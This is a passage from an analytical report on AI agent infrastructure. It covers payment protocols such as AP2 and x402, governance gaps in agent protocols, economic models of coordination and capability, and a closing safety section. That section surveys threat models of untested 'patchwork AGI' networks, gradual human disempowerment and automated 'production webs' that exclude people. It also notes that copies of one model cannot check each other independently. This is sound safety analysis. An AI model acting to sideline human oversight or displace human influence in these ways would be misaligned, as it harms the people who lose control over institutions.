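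AP2 doesn't yet cover sub-agents, and its specification leaves passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another for later. In the financial analysis, the user gives permission to Agent A, but Agent B does the searching and may find the seller. For now, A can keep the mandate and make every purchase itself, using the offers B reports. This is workable in a small team, but A has to understand each offer well enough to place the order.

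Alternatively, A could sign a narrower permission for B, such as 50 cents for revenue data within the next ten minutes. The seller would then have to check the user's signature on A's permission and A's signature on B's, and confirm that B's limits fall within A's. Someone would also have to keep a running total of the spending. If the user's budget is $5 and A gives 50 cents to each of twenty sub-agents, they could all stay within their own limits and still spend $10 in total.

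AP2 also doesn't prove which agent is shopping. According to Eco, a stablecoin company, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol does this by adding a signed identity to each web request the agent sends. Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, which turns the user's approval into evidence that a bank, card network or merchant can check independently while seeing only the parts it needs. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for secure login, says AP2 defines consent and Verifiable Intent proves it. Google and Mastercard have given both to the alliance, where work to standardize AP2 will continue.

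OpenAI and Stripe have the Agentic Commerce Protocol for shopping. An agent opens a checkout with the merchant and pays with a token that stands in for the user's card and works only for that merchant, up to a set amount. AP2 leaves shopping to other protocols, including the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). A business that uses UCP can declare in a file on its website that it accepts AP2 mandates. A shop that wants customers from every AI assistant may have to support both systems.

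### Buying a two-cent query

Toolradar, a software directory, lists Stripe's fee for online card payments in the US as 2.9% plus 30 cents. If the seller charged two cents for Acme's 2023 revenue figure, the fee would be just over 30 cents, about fifteen times the price. Stripe refuses card payments below 50 cents for this reason. Even at 50 cents, the fee would take 63% of the payment, and the seller would have to charge about $14 to bring the fee down to 5%.

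x402 is a protocol that puts the payment inside the web request. Its name comes from 402, the web's "Payment Required" status code, which had gone largely unused for decades. Coinbase's *FAQ* describes the exchange:

1. The agent requests the figure from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a header that gives the price, the currency and where to send the money.
3. The agent's wallet software signs a payment of two cents in USDC, a digital token tied to the US dollar.
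4. The agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached.
5. The seller passes the payment to a facilitator, a company that checks it and submits it to a blockchain. This takes about a second.
6. The server returns the figure and a confirmation of the payment.

The agent doesn't open an account, enter a card or obtain an access key from the seller. The same exchange works for an MCP tool, where the tool returns the price as an error result and the agent repeats the call with payment. x402 can also work with AP2. A published AP2 sample purchase uses mandates to give permission and x402 to move the money.

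Coinbase, which created x402 and runs a facilitator, charges sellers a tenth of a cent per payment after the first thousand each month. That is 5% of a two-cent sale. The table compares this with the card fee, and with selling $10 of credit at a time to avoid a fee on each small sale.

| Way to pay | Fee per query | What the seller keeps | What the buyer must put in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One card payment of two cents | 30.06 cents | A loss of 28.06 cents | Two cents, which Stripe would refuse |
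| $10 of credit bought by card, for 500 queries | 0.12 cents | 1.88 cents | $10 that only this seller accepts |
| x402 through Coinbase, after the free payments | 0.10 cents | 1.90 cents | A USDC balance that other x402 sellers also accept |

For a regular customer, then, x402 is hardly cheaper than prepaid credit. It makes more difference to an agent that needs one figure from a seller it may never use again. With prepaid credit, that agent would leave $9.98 unspent, so most buyers would give up on the purchase and most sellers wouldn't offer single queries. As with shared protocols, the benefit is greatest for connections that agents use only once. Better models can't easily provide this benefit, because a two-cent card payment would still fall below the 50-cent minimum.

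The saving comes more from the payment method than from the protocol. Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain startup, launched a rival called the Machine Payments Protocol in March 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that Visa wrote its specifications for card payments. But Stripe's *Machine payments* still lists the 50-cent minimum for cards, compared with one cent for stablecoins such as USDC. Sellers can also charge in fractions of a cent during a session, as long as the final payment reaches one cent.

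The two camps overlap. Coinbase has handed x402 to a new foundation, which began operating in July 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026) lists 40 members of the new foundation, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe, and says the protocol will support cards as well as stablecoins. Unless card companies change their fees, a card payment through x402 would still be too expensive for a two-cent query.

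### Who pays for a mistake

If a card customer disputes a charge, the bank can take the money back from the seller. Toolradar lists a $15 Stripe fee for each dispute, even if the seller wins. A seller charging two cents a query would need the revenue from 750 queries to cover that fee, so no seller could offer this protection at that price.

An x402 payment is final once it settles, and the buyer gets a refund only if the seller chooses to send the money back. An agent stuck in a loop could buy the same piece of data 10,000 times at two cents each and lose $200. Coinbase's software therefore lets the buyer limit the size of each payment, total spending over a period, and which sellers the agent may pay. A limit of $2 a day would stop the loop after 100 purchases. An agent may also pay twice if it signs a new payment because the first is slow to settle.

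Better records help only with some disputes. x402 has an optional extension in which the seller signs its offer and a receipt, so the buyer can prove what the seller promised. AP2's mandates and receipts show what the user approved and what each company saw, but the specification doesn't cover how to use them to settle a dispute. Suppose the user approved buying Acme's 2023 revenue for up to five cents, and the agent bought the figure under the old accounting rule. The signatures would all be valid even though the user got the wrong number.

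Checking the data now costs far more than buying it. If a person who earns $30 an hour spends six minutes checking the figure, the check costs $3, or 150 times the two-cent price. Buying the figure from a second seller as well would add only another two cents, but Agent A would still have to decide which seller to believe if the two figures disagreed.

Marketplaces offer little help with that decision. Coinbase runs one for x402 called the Bazaar, which lists a service automatically after its first successful payment through Coinbase's facilitator. Sellers don't have to apply, and they can make that first payment themselves. Coinbase advises buyers to treat the Bazaar as a catalog and not an endorsement. Services that stop getting traffic fall in the rankings, so sales have some influence on what agents find. But a seller that buys from itself gets its money back and loses only the facilitator's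 fee. Making 2,000 such purchases in a month would cost a dollar, and they could keep the service from falling in the rankings unless Coinbase filters them out. Reviews and sales figures are useful on shopping sites partly because faking them takes some money and effort, and cheap payments make faking easier.

### Decisions that involve several agents

Companies may also want groups of agents to make decisions together. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, asked whether existing protocols can express how such a group should work. In their example, a company wants five agents to judge whether a software design meets its compliance rules. A moderator admits a security reviewer, who challenges a claim and asks for evidence. The agents vote, and the reviewer's objection stays in the record. If the group's average confidence falls below 60%, a person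 takes over.

Kang and Diponegoro checked five specifications, as of June 2026, for six functions: membership, deliberation, voting, preserving dissent, passing decisions to a person, and audit. The five were MCP, A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, Agent Network Protocol and ERC-8004, a draft standard for keeping agents' identities and ratings on the Ethereum blockchain. None fully supports any of the functions. IBM's protocol and ERC-8004 each partly support two, MCP and A2A each partly support one, and Agent Network Protocol supports none. None of the five provides for voting, preserving dissent or passing decisions to a person.

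The test partly explains the low scores. The designers of these protocols wanted to connect tools and delegate tasks, not support group decisions. Kang and Diponegoro also counted only what a specification defines, not what developers can build on top of it. An agent can already send a vote as an ordinary A2A message, although the other agents' software won't be able to count it. Some of the details are also out of date. IBM's protocol had already merged into A2A, and MCP got its one point, for audit, partly because it kept session records, which the July revision removed.

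Of the six gaps, the audit gap probably adds the most work to verification. If a buyer doubts a figure, it may need records from the orchestrator, the seller's agent and the database behind it. Each owner keeps records in its own format and could alter them. Payment records are more reliable because signed mandates and blockchain entries are hard to change unnoticed, but they don't show how the seller's agent arrived at its answer.

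Because there are no membership rules, companies repeat one another's checks. If ten companies could jointly admit a data seller, and expel it for selling bad data, one thorough check could serve all ten. As it is, each must check the seller itself or trust a marketplace. Kang and Diponegoro found the same weakness in Amazon's commercial AgentCore registry, which has search, access controls and activity logs but doesn't score agents' trustworthiness or verify what they can do.

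Every developer now decides separately when an agent should stop and ask a person, and a customer can't learn the remote agent's rule from its Agent Card. The customer may have to check everything because it doesn't know which answers a person has already reviewed. Group decisions suffer similar harm when dissent isn't recorded, because a reviewer who sees only the final verdict won't know that the security agent objected. The gaps in voting and deliberation mostly add communication, because each group has to invent its own procedure. They don't affect a two-cent purchase.

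Kang and Diponegoro expected these gaps to narrow within six to twelve months, most likely through A2A extensions, but they found that nobody had proposed a governance extension. An audit extension would face the same obstacle as Eon's provenance extension, because a seller with unreliable data would have little reason to adopt it.

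## Economic theory: what cheaper coordination should do to output

Predictions that cheaper coordination would greatly raise output are usually based on economic theories about what limits cooperation. These theories were developed long before AI agents existed, to explain people and companies, and some of their reasoning doesn't carry over to software.

### Why companies exist

In the 1930s, economists usually said that prices coordinate production. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why so many people then work under an employer's direction instead of selling each piece of work on a market. He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. With a long-term service, the buyer often can't say in advance exactly what the seller should do. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, in which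 the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

Directing people has costs too. As a firm grows, each extra transaction may become harder to organize, and managers may use resources less well. Coase concluded that a firm tends to grow until organizing one more transaction internally would cost as much as using the market or leaving the work to another firm. In the financial analysis, Agent A directs B, C and D much as a firm would, but gets the missing year of data from the market.

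Cheaper coordination can move this boundary either way. Coase noted that most inventions change both the cost of using markets and the cost of organizing within a firm, so the telephone would make firms smaller if it cut the first more than the second. MCP and A2A could also have either effect, because a company can use them to link its own agents or to reach other people's. Public registries and payment systems mostly help with outsiders. If coordination inside companies gets cheaper faster, a few companies might run enormous teams of agents and seldom need to find or pay outside ones. Aggregate competence could still rise, but x402 would contribute little to it. Theories also differ on whether firms and markets compete. *Toward a Unified Transaction Cost Theory of Economic Organization* (Davis, 2003) presents a model in which they complement each other and firms grow as trade between them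 grows.

### Knowledge spread across many owners

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central planner could run an economy well because nobody can gather all the knowledge it requires. Much of that knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which ship has spare room or which machine is idle. The "man on the spot" knows these things, and he learns what he needs to know about conditions elsewhere from prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises and users economize on it, most of them without learning why.

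*Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) extends this idea to AI agents. Markets coordinate work that no participant could plan alone, so markets that include agents might achieve what no single AI model can. The paper, whose authors are both from the company Fewsats, identifies four barriers to this: identity, service discovery, interfaces and payments. Its argument is close to the comparative reading of the claim, but it rests on an analogy with human markets.

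The analogy works better for tin than for data. Prices reduce the need for communication most when buyers already agree on what they are buying. A tin buyer usually knows what a ton of tin is, and so needs little information beyond the price. But a price of two cents for Acme's 2023 revenue figure doesn't show which accounting rule the seller used.

Better AI models may also weaken Hayek's argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, point out that AI can turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, and can help headquarters process much more of it. Their early example is a central computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies that, in the 1980s, told each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. They expect powerful AI to produce larger firms and less local autonomy. One strong model with access to everyone's records would then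 replace some of the agents that a network connects. But data sellers have commercial reasons to keep their records to themselves, no matter how well a model could read them.

### How large a team should be

Adam Smith thought the size of the market was the main limit on how far workers could specialize. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992), Becker and Murphy argue that the cost of combining specialists usually matters more. They give the example of the pin factories in Smith's England, which didn't merge and divide the work more finely, probably because merging would have cost more than it gained. Similarly, most pediatricians don't specialize in a single childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several specialists to find out.

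In Becker and Murphy's theory, workers start out identical and become more productive by concentrating on fewer tasks. A larger team allows narrower specialization, but it also gives members more opportunities to shirk, provide misleading information and hold up other people's work. The best team size is the point at which the problems added by one more member would just offset the gains from further specialization.

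A simplified version of their equation shows what this implies for agents. The numbers here are invented for illustration. In a team of n agents, let each agent's output be

a·n^θ − c·n

where a is individual capability and c is the coordination cost that each team member adds for every agent. The exponent θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much each agent gains from working in a larger team. If θ is 0.5, then n^θ is the square root of n, so a team four times as large doubles each agent's output before coordination costs.

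One more member adds about a/(2√n) to each agent's output and c to its costs. Net output per agent is highest when these are equal, at n = (a/2c)². Each agent then produces a²/2c and spends a²/4c on coordination, for a net output of a²/4c. With a = 10 and c = 1, the best team has 25 agents, each producing 50 and spending 25 on coordination, which leaves 25. The table shows net output per agent at the best team size for other values of a and c.

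| | c = 1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10 | 25 | 50 | 250 |
| a = 12 | 36 | 72 | 360 |
| a = 20 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |

Halving the coordination cost doubles output, while doubling capability quadruples it, because more capable agents each produce more and also make a larger team worthwhile. In the freeze test, halving c alone adds 25 to output, doubling a alone adds 75, and doing both adds 175. The multiplicative reading is therefore true here, but only because the equation multiplies capability by the gain from teamwork, and someone who doubts that reading would start from a different equation.

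A tenfold fall in c raises output from 25 to 250, while a 20% improvement in capability raises it only to 36. Capability would have to increase by a factor of about 3.2 to match the tenfold fall in c. The comparative reading can therefore be true if coordination costs fall very quickly while AI models improve slowly. If both improve by the same factor, the improvement in capability always raises output more.

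For any θ between 0 and 1, a 1% rise in capability raises output by about 1/(1−θ)%, and a 1% fall in coordination cost raises it by about θ/(1−θ)%. Economists call these figures elasticities, and the one for capability is always larger by exactly one.

| θ | Elasticity for capability | Elasticity for cost | Effect of a tenfold fall in c on output | Rise in a with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
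| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 10,000 times | 6.3 times |

The last row is absurd as a forecast, because with a = 10 and c = 1 the best team size would grow from about 33,000 agents to more than three billion. But it shows how much the result depends on θ, which nobody can estimate from human workplaces.

### What drives the result

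Most of the gain from the tenfold fall in coordination costs comes from larger teams. When θ is 0.5, the best team size rises from 25 agents to 2,500, but few jobs divide usefully into 2,500 parts. If a job can use at most 25 agents, the tenfold fall raises output per agent from 25 to only 47.5. Eliminating coordination costs altogether would raise it to 50, while doubling capability would raise it to 75.

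The gain in output also depends on how fast coordination costs grow with team size. The equation makes each agent's cost proportional to team size, as if every agent had to deal with every other. Becker and Murphy's own version lets costs rise faster or slower. If each agent's cost rose with the square of team size, the tenfold fall in c would only roughly double output, even with θ at 0.5 and no limit on team size.

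An orchestrator can slow this growth. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig compare a hub, which needs n links, with a fully decentralized group, which needs n(n−1) if each direction counts separately. For 25 agents, that is 25 links instead of 600. But all the information then has to pass through the hub, and in their theory headquarters can process only a limited amount. A stronger model as orchestrator could raise that limit and make larger teams possible even if no protocol changes.

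People and software also have different reasons to specialize. Becker and Murphy's workers gain from specializing because each has limited time to learn. An AI developer can train a model on many subjects once and then copy it, so the copies don't each need to specialize. Agents may still gain from working in parallel, using different tools or having access to private data. But these gains depend on the task, and some could shrink as models improve. Becker and Murphy mention economists who also train as lawyers so they don't have to coordinate with lawyers. A more general AI model similarly needs less coordination when it handles the search, the accounts and the code itself. In the equation, that would raise a but might also lower θ, making cheaper coordination less valuable.

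In the equation, a larger team can also make up for less capable agents. Before coordination costs, 10,000 agents with a capability of 1 produce as much as 100 agents with a capability of 10. That may be reasonable for checking invoices, but a thousand agents that can't follow a proof may not find its mistake. Becker and Murphy assume that the finished product requires every task and that every worker can learn all of them. If no available agent can do one of the required tasks, a larger team doesn't help.

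At the best team size, coordination always takes the fraction θ of gross output, because teams grow as coordination gets cheaper. With θ at 0.5, a tenfold fall in c raises each agent's coordination spending from 25 to 250. High measured overhead is therefore not enough to show that a team of agents is too large.

### Agents that shop and negotiate

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak et al., 2025) applies Coase's argument to markets in which AI agents act for people and businesses. Agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. An agent can compare thousands of options where a person would look at a few. Because its time costs so little, it can also bargain for longer. For example, it could start negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026 while keeping many other negotiations open. People could also delegate small jobs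 they would never have bothered to do themselves.

Much of this saving comes from the agent's own ability to read, compare and negotiate, which counts as model progress under the freeze test. Infrastructure contributes by making sellers reachable and small payments possible. The chapter therefore gives more support to the prediction that coordination will get cheaper than to the claim that protocols will be the main cause.

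Making an action easier can also cause congestion. If 100 people each apply for five of 20 jobs, employers receive 500 applications. If agents make applying almost effortless and everyone applies for all 20, employers receive 2,000. At six minutes per application, screening time rises from 50 hours to 200, so the effort applicants save creates more work for employers. Some employers may find a better candidate, but Shahidi and colleagues warn that applications customized by AI can also make it harder to pick the right person.

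A small fee for each application would discourage mass applications. Shahidi and colleagues suggest fees for social media posts, and they describe a Cloudflare service that lets websites charge agents for visits. Payment systems such as x402 could make very small fees practical. They would then raise output by preventing some connections, which is a less obvious benefit of payment infrastructure.

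Sellers may respond to better shoppers by making prices harder to compare, which economists call price obfuscation. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them. When products differ, lower search costs can even raise prices. Platforms may also provide their own agents, which Shahidi and colleagues compare to the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. These agents are convenient and have access to the platform's data, but they may steer buyers toward what the platform wants to sell. The chapter treats the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

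*Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild's published comment on the chapter, argues that gains may eventually come from cheap, frequent transactions. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be adopted first in high-stakes markets that already use human intermediaries, such as real estate. Rothschild agrees that this makes sense while agents are fitting into existing ways of working. But he argues that once businesses redesign their work around agents, they could trade items priced below a cent, which would be impractical if a person had to take part. The two-cent query is close to this case, where the payment system does determine whether a sale can happen.

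Rothschild also expects communication friction to become the main bottleneck. In theory, agents that communicate in ordinary language could reduce it almost to zero, but platforms can keep it high by refusing to work with outside agents. This friction is mostly what earlier sections called connection cost. Ordinary language wouldn't have stopped Agent C from leaving out the footnote, and a better protocol won't open a platform that blocks outside agents because doing so is profitable.

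*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a theoretical model by Liang in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. The clones can search an infinite population but represent their owners imperfectly. When a good match depends on enough characteristics, even small errors in representation outweigh the benefit of the larger search, and people do better meeting just two others in person.

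Hadfield and Koh also doubt that the usual limits on firm size apply to AI. People can pass on only so much of what they know, and most dislike work. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers might design them not to shirk, which would make very large organizations of agents practical. But developers can't yet be sure what goals their agents have learned, so owners may still need to monitor them. Many agents may also be copies of the same model and make the same mistakes, so if Agent A has a copy of itself check its work, the check isn't independent.

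### Which part of the cost falls

The equation combines all coordination costs into one term, c, and Becker and Murphy likewise combine shirking, disputes and poor communication. But protocols don't reduce these costs equally. They mainly reduce the cost of connecting agents. They do less to improve communication and, as the example of Acme's revenue showed, very little to help with verification.

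Suppose connection makes up 30% of c and a protocol eliminates that part. With θ at 0.5 and a = 10, c falls from 1 to 0.7 and output rises from 25 to about 36. A 20% improvement in capability would raise output by about the same amount. For a protocol to cut c tenfold, connection would have to make up at least 90% of the original c.

| Connection's share of c | Output if connection becomes free | Rise in capability with the same effect |
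|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 5% |
| 30% | 36 | 20% |
| 50% | 50 | 41% |
| 90% | 250 | 216% |

The earlier example, with ten hours to build a connector and six minutes of checking per use, can fall at either end of this range. Connection takes up about 9% of the combined time if an agent uses the connector a thousand times, and 99% if it uses the connector once. A tenfold fall in c is therefore plausible only for one-off links. But a one-off purchase may need much more than six minutes of checking because the seller is unfamiliar. If checking took ten hours, eliminating the connection time would only halve the total.

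A protocol can also change how costs grow with team size. When each agent needs one adapter instead of a connector to every other agent, the cost of connecting agents no longer limits team size, but communication and verification costs may still rise with each new member. Once connection costs are gone, even a perfect protocol cannot reduce c further.

Capability and cost are also hard to separate. MCP raises a when it gives an agent access to company accounts, because the agent can then do more by itself. A better model lowers c when it notices an ambiguous accounting rule and prevents a costly error. Assuming that models affect only a and protocols affect only c will therefore assign credit wrongly.

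### What theory can't settle

With θ at 0.5, the equation implies that cheaper coordination has the larger effect only if coordination costs, c, fall by more than the square of the factor by which capability, a, rises. For example, c must fall fourfold to match a doubling of a. To predict which will have the larger effect over a year, a forecaster would need to know θ, how fast each part of c is falling, and how fast a is rising on the same tasks. None of these theories provides those values for AI agents, and the values probably differ between buying data, writing software and proving theorems.

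The equation also omits the time teams need to reach their new best size, and businesses took years to reorganize around some earlier technologies. Theory can't predict whether sellers will offer their data, whether platforms will admit outside agents, or whether institutions for identity and liability will develop. Hadfield and Koh point out that markets depend on legal identities, registration and records of past behavior, which society built for people and companies.

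Becker and Murphy note that standard growth accounting has no entry for cheaper coordination among human workers. Its effect is combined with that of better technology in the "residual", the growth left over after economists have counted the inputs they can measure. Comparing the output of AI agents in 2024 and 2026 would likewise combine the effects of cheaper coordination and better models. Separating them requires experiments in which the AI model stays the same while its tools or teammates change.

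## Safety arguments: general capability and loss of human influence without a stronger model

AI safety researchers have asked what could go wrong if agents could do far more together than alone. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do, and its developer could test it before release. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a network of weaker agents might reach the same level first, without anyone testing the network. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different danger, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over their work, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

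### The patchwork AGI argument

The argument that Tomašev and colleagues make for patchwork AGI has six steps:

1. Agents have uneven skills. A model may solve a doctoral-level problem and then fail an easy one, and different harnesses and tools make agents differ further.
2. An orchestrator can split a task and send each part to the agent that does it best.
3. Protocols and registries let the orchestrator find those agents.
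4. If connecting agents costs almost nothing, companies will deploy many of them and the network will become dense.
5. A dense network may therefore cover the full range of human tasks before any single agent does.
6. People may not notice, because developers test agents one at a time.

The fourth step determines when the risk arrives. Companies that adopted electricity and computers spent heavily on reorganizing before their productivity rose, and the same may happen with agents. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will stay sparse and the risk will come later. If standards bring the cost close to zero, Tomašev and colleagues think "hyper-adoption" could outpace work on safety. The change could also be sudden if someone introduced an orchestrator much better at dividing and assigning work.

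They present all this as possible but give no probability. Some of their evidence is also out of date. When they wrote, most models could manage only software tasks that take a person less than three hours, whereas agents now often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) supports a similar view by analogy with personal computers, which gained much of their value from being connected. Connecting computers made them far more useful, but it didn't enable them to do everything a person can. The analogy therefore supports the additive reading of the claim about infrastructure, but it is little evidence about general intelligence.

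### The debt to Comprehensive AI Services

Much of the idea comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which general intelligence comes from many AI services that each do a limited job, such as translation. Large organizations already work this way. No one at a chemical company has to master all of organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations. Drexler pictured all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile covering part of it. A service that develops other services would build new ones to fill any gaps.

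Drexler offered CAIS partly as a safer route to powerful AI, because a company can test a stable translation service more easily than a system that keeps rewriting itself. Tomašev and colleagues worry about a network that nobody designed. CAIS also adds missing capabilities by training new models, which counts as model progress under the freeze test. The patchwork argument relies more on combining existing agents, so it is more relevant to what infrastructure alone could do.

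### Objections and replies

Many agents run on the same few models, so their skills may not be complementary. Tomašev and colleagues reply that harnesses and tools specialize the copies. This is convincing for access, since one agent may be able to read a private database while another can make payments, but it is less convincing for reasoning. Mixing models from different developers should help more. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that no single model led in every domain, with some ahead in mathematics and others in code. But Tomašev and colleagues also expect copies of one model to work together more smoothly than different models do.

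Even when agents have complementary skills, something has to choose the right one, and that may require a very capable model. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routers, which are methods for sending each question to one of several models. For about 83% of the questions in their own nine-model benchmark, at least one model answered correctly, but the best routers scored only about 68%. Across five benchmarks, even the best router configurations fell 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points short of perfect selection. The routers had mostly learned which models were good on average, and missed cases where a usually weaker model had the right answer. Ten times more training data, larger text encoders and fine-tuning together added an average of 1.24 points.

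*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) warns against treating that gap as usable capability, since it may be impossible to tell in advance which model will be right. But these routers choose before any model has started work. An orchestrator can read a partial answer and change its choice, and Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers that kind of information.

In *ToolOrchestra* (2025), Su, Diao and colleagues give the best evidence that a small model can direct larger ones. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to choose among tools and other models, rewarding it for answering correctly, keeping costs low and following the user's preferences. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many disciplines, while GPT-5 scored 35.1% at a higher cost. However, GPT-5 was one of the models it could call, so the experiment shows that the model directing the others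 doesn't have to be a frontier model, but not that a network can do without one. Newer single models have far surpassed both scores.

Orchestration is also a skill that models have to learn. Without special training, GPT-5 sent most of its work to its smaller relative GPT-5-mini, while the small model Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5. *E³-Orch* (2026) reports that enlarging an orchestrator from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters improved every result and raised its score on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, from 15.2% to 20.5%. In *AgentOrch* (2026), models had to plan every call and the flow of data between calls before starting, and training raised their accuracy by about 12 points on average. The freeze test counts all of these as model gains, so if a better orchestrator made a network generally capable, protocols would be only part of the cause.

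The other agents also need some minimum ability. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a mathematical model of how agents settle into roles, concludes that "crude agents sustain a coder and a reviewer, not an organization."

Finding an agent is also different from knowing what it can do. In most registries, sellers describe their own agents. Su and colleagues instead collected each model's attempts at ten sample tasks and had another model write the description from the results. A registry could do the same, but someone would have to pay for the tests, and a seller could replace the model behind its agent the next day.

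Perhaps the most serious objection is that one strong model could take over the specialists' work. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, says the report neglected foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many jobs. A company can now use one model for translation and coding instead of training two. One of Drexler's examples of specialization was a translation system in which a manager component passed pieces of each sentence to small "expert" networks. These experts were all inside a single model, so they needed no protocol to reach one another.

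Tomašev and colleagues reply that frontier models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses will keep using cheaper specialists that are good enough. This explains why a market for specialists might last, but not why that market would reach general capability first. If the frontier model can already do the hardest parts, the specialists mostly save money. They would still raise aggregate competence, because it is measured at a given cost. *Position* (2026), which argues that systems of agents are a foreseeable path to AGI, appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, by which no learner can be perfect at every conceivable task. But a network as a whole is also a learner, so the theorem applies to it too. Private data and legal permissions are better reasons to expect networks to last, because a model can't acquire either by becoming more intelligent.

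People in the network may also supply the missing skill. Tomašev and colleagues admit that general capability is almost trivial if people can do the difficult parts. They would still count a network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks. To measure AI capability, it would be better to remove the people and see which tasks fail. The weaker sense still matters for safety because a network that can hire an electrician can affect the physical world without a robot.

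Given these objections, the argument is most convincing for a network with at least one strong model, a trained orchestrator, and agents that have different data and permissions. It is much less convincing for a large group of mediocre agents.

### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies, cultures and states mostly serve people today. Some of people's influence is deliberate, as when they vote or boycott a company. The rest exists because institutions need people. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and, Kulveit and colleagues note, can become less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, other governments could be in a similar position even while elections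 continued.

Workers' wages give companies a reason to make what workers want. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labor has received around 60% of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. If wages shrank and nothing replaced them, companies would have less reason to make what people need. People might stay comfortable but lose their say over what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford land, energy or food.

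One institution can't easily make up for the influence people lose over another. A government could tax AI companies and support the people they displaced, but those people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. AI companies could also use their profits to lobby against the tax.

Kulveit and colleagues assume very capable AI, with "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions," from labor and decision-making to art and companionship. They also write that humans could lose influence without any single transformative advance. Both can be true, because many small improvements can add up to a large one. But they don't show that connecting today's models better would be enough to cause that loss.

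*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, lists the competence required for gradual loss of control as "variable" and describes the risk as involving many agents. This leaves open whether each system must be highly capable. An employer, for example, may not care whether one system or twenty did the work.

### Whether cheap coordination lowers the bar

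Suppose a job consists of ten tasks and the best single agent can do seven. The employer still needs a person, but may not if other agents can do the remaining three and are easy to connect. Easier coordination therefore reduces the range of tasks each agent must be able to do.

Connecting agents doesn't reduce the reliability needed, and splitting up the work can increase it. If each of the ten tasks succeeds 99% of the time, one agent that could do them all would finish the job correctly about 90% of the time. If ten agents do one task each, and each of the nine handoffs between them loses something important 3% of the time, the success rate falls to about 69%. As with the missing footnote in the financial analysis, a protocol wouldn't prevent most of that loss.

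The cost of replacing someone depends on which part of coordination becomes cheaper. In the invented example below, an employee costs $300 a day and agents can do the same work.

| Daily cost | Connection is a large share | Connection is a small share |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | $60 | $60 |
| Connection | $100 | $50 |
| Communication and verification | $200 | $250 |
| Total | $360 | $360 |
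| Total if connection becomes free | $260 | $310 |

With either set of costs, the employer would keep the employee at first. If connecting the agents becomes free, they cost less than the employee in the first case but not in the second, although the models are identical. So infrastructure can lead to replacement without a stronger model, but only where the agents are already competent and checking them is fairly cheap. Jobs in which mistakes are expensive or hard to spot should be among the last that agents take over.

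Infrastructure could also change whom other companies want to deal with. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by Critch and Russell in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they can close deals faster. These companies eventually form a "production web" that no longer needs human workers or customers. Shared protocols and payment systems would make such deals easier. Once enough suppliers sold mainly through agents, a company that left purchasing to people might be too slow to compete, even if those people made better decisions.

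### Incentives and adoption

AI systems can be competent without being put in charge of anything. Kulveit and colleagues list several reasons why companies would hand over work to them. Competitors may do so first, copying an AI system is much cheaper than training a person, and employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to replace. Governments face pressure from rival states to do the same, and may like having officials that don't build up power of their own.

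Drexler expected these pressures to be much weaker at the top of an organization. Speed matters in tactical decisions, but quality matters more in strategic ones, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options to a person. Senior decision-makers will probably want to keep their authority. Kulveit and colleagues would accept that people may keep it formally, but they describe politicians who still sign laws while depending on AI to propose, draft and explain them. Whether those politicians have lost their influence depends on whether they could still reject the advice and would know when to.

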